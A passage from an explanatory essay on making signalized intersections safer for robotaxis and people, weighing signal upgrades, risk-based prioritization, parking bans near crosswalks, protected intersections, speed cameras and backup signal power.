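Better signal timing can pay for itself much sooner. Chace reports that new traffic management equipment at eight intersections in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, removed 17,200 hours of delay a year without requiring any car to have a radio. That is 2,150 hours per intersection, worth about $51,000 at the same $24 an hour, so an upgrade at the top of the Berkeley price range would pay for itself in about a year. The figure comes from a supplier's project, probably at busy intersections with a lot of delay to remove, and would not apply to every signal.

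A city could therefore justify buying the detectors to reduce delay, then add a radio at lower cost. Robotaxis would then benefit from equipment the city had already found worth buying. Stalls like those in the San Francisco blackout need a separate remedy, such as backup power for the signals.

### Starting with the worst intersections

Grembek and colleagues never proposed equipping every signal at once. They suggested ranking intersections by risk and spending limited money on the most dangerous.

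Suppose the worst 5% of signals, about 15,000, accounted for a quarter of all deaths at signals. Equipping only these would cost $375 million to $750 million and would cover five times as many deaths per dollar as equipping all 300,000.

The worst 5% of signals are hard to identify. In this example, each of them would have a death about once every 14 years. If deaths occurred at random at that rate, about 70% of these signals would have none in a five-year record. Each of the other 285,000 signals would be much safer, but there are so many of them that over 15,000 would have at least one death in the same period. More than three-quarters of the signals with a death in those five years would therefore belong to the safer 95%.

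It is also easy to overrate a remedy, because an intersection that a city picks after an unusually bad year tends to have fewer crashes the next year whatever the city does. Chace says that some American cities had 33% fewer crashes year over year after installing systems that detect conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians. Part of that drop may be a return to the usual rate, and estimating how much would require a comparison with similar intersections that didn't get the systems.

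The Berkeley engineers' method can be used before anyone has died, because a map gives the conflict zones and rough estimates of queues show how often a blind zone will appear. Counts of injuries and near misses would help to check the ranking. Robotaxi companies could also contribute data, because their logs should show where the cars most often creep forward to see, brake for someone who has just appeared, or wait behind a blocked turn. Chace describes Texas using near-miss data from a private company to choose where to change its roads, so there is some precedent for buying such data.

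Installing radios only at selected intersections suits a driverless fleet fairly well, because the cars must be able to cross the rest without them anyway. It suits human drivers less well, since few people will pay for a receiver that they can use at only one signal in 20.

### Changes that need no radio

Some of the same money could be used to remove the blind zone. Suppose a van two metres wide is parked against the kerb just before a crosswalk, and a car approaches with a sensor at the middle of its front end, two metres to the side of the van. By similar triangles, the sensor first has a view of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb when the car is twice as far from the pedestrian's path as the van is. If the van's front is one metre from that path, the car has two metres to stop. With the half-second reaction and firm braking used earlier, it can go no faster than 6 mph to stop in time.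 If the city bans parking for six metres before the crosswalk, the car has 12 metres and can travel at up to 21 mph. The ban requires paint and perhaps a post, and it helps every driver and pedestrian from the first day.

It can't help with a queue of moving traffic or a building on the corner. For left turns across a queue, as in the Tempe crash, a protected arrow stops the conflicting traffic but leaves less green time for other traffic.

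Rebuilding the corner is more expensive. Grembek and colleagues describe "protected intersections", where concrete islands force right-turning cars to slow to 5 to 10 mph and separate them from cyclists. At 10 mph, a car can stop in about four metres. The first American example, in Davis, California, cost $1 million, as much as 20 to 40 of the engineers' upgrades. The design also removes the separate right-turn lane, so it delays traffic even when no cyclists are present. After Berkeley built one, some drivers cut through the bike lane to avoid the queue. The design's great advantage is that nobody has to receive or heed a message.

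Results from such measures vary. On 12 New York streets where the city introduced slow zones, casualties fell by only 4%, and crashes with injuries or deaths rose on half of the streets. Pedestrian deaths across the city then fell by 45% between 2013 and 2017, after the city combined strict enforcement with street redesign and a head start for pedestrians at signals. Nobody can tell from the total how much each measure contributed. USDOT reports that crashes on Roosevelt Boulevard in Philadelphia fell by 36% in the year after the city installed speed cameras, while there was no improvement in the rest of the city. That comparison makes the result more convincing, although a road chosen for its bad record may still have improved partly by chance.

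Traffic signals can also protect people from drivers who ignore red lights. Chace describes equipment that detects a speeding vehicle about to enter an intersection and holds the other lights at red until it has passed. Robotaxis and human drivers would both benefit just by obeying their own red lights. The method works only around the time the lights change. It might have prevented the crash at Folsom and 11th Streets, where the Waymo had only just moved off, if a detector had registered the fleeing car far enough back. It would not have helped in Mountain View, because the Google car's light had already been green for six seconds when the van came through.

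Backup batteries for traffic signals have a similar advantage in a power cut. If the signals stay lit, people and software don't have to work out whose turn it is, and robotaxis don't need to ask remote staff about a dark signal. Batteries run for a limited time, so a city would do well to install the first ones at junctions where a blockage would delay fire engines and ambulances.
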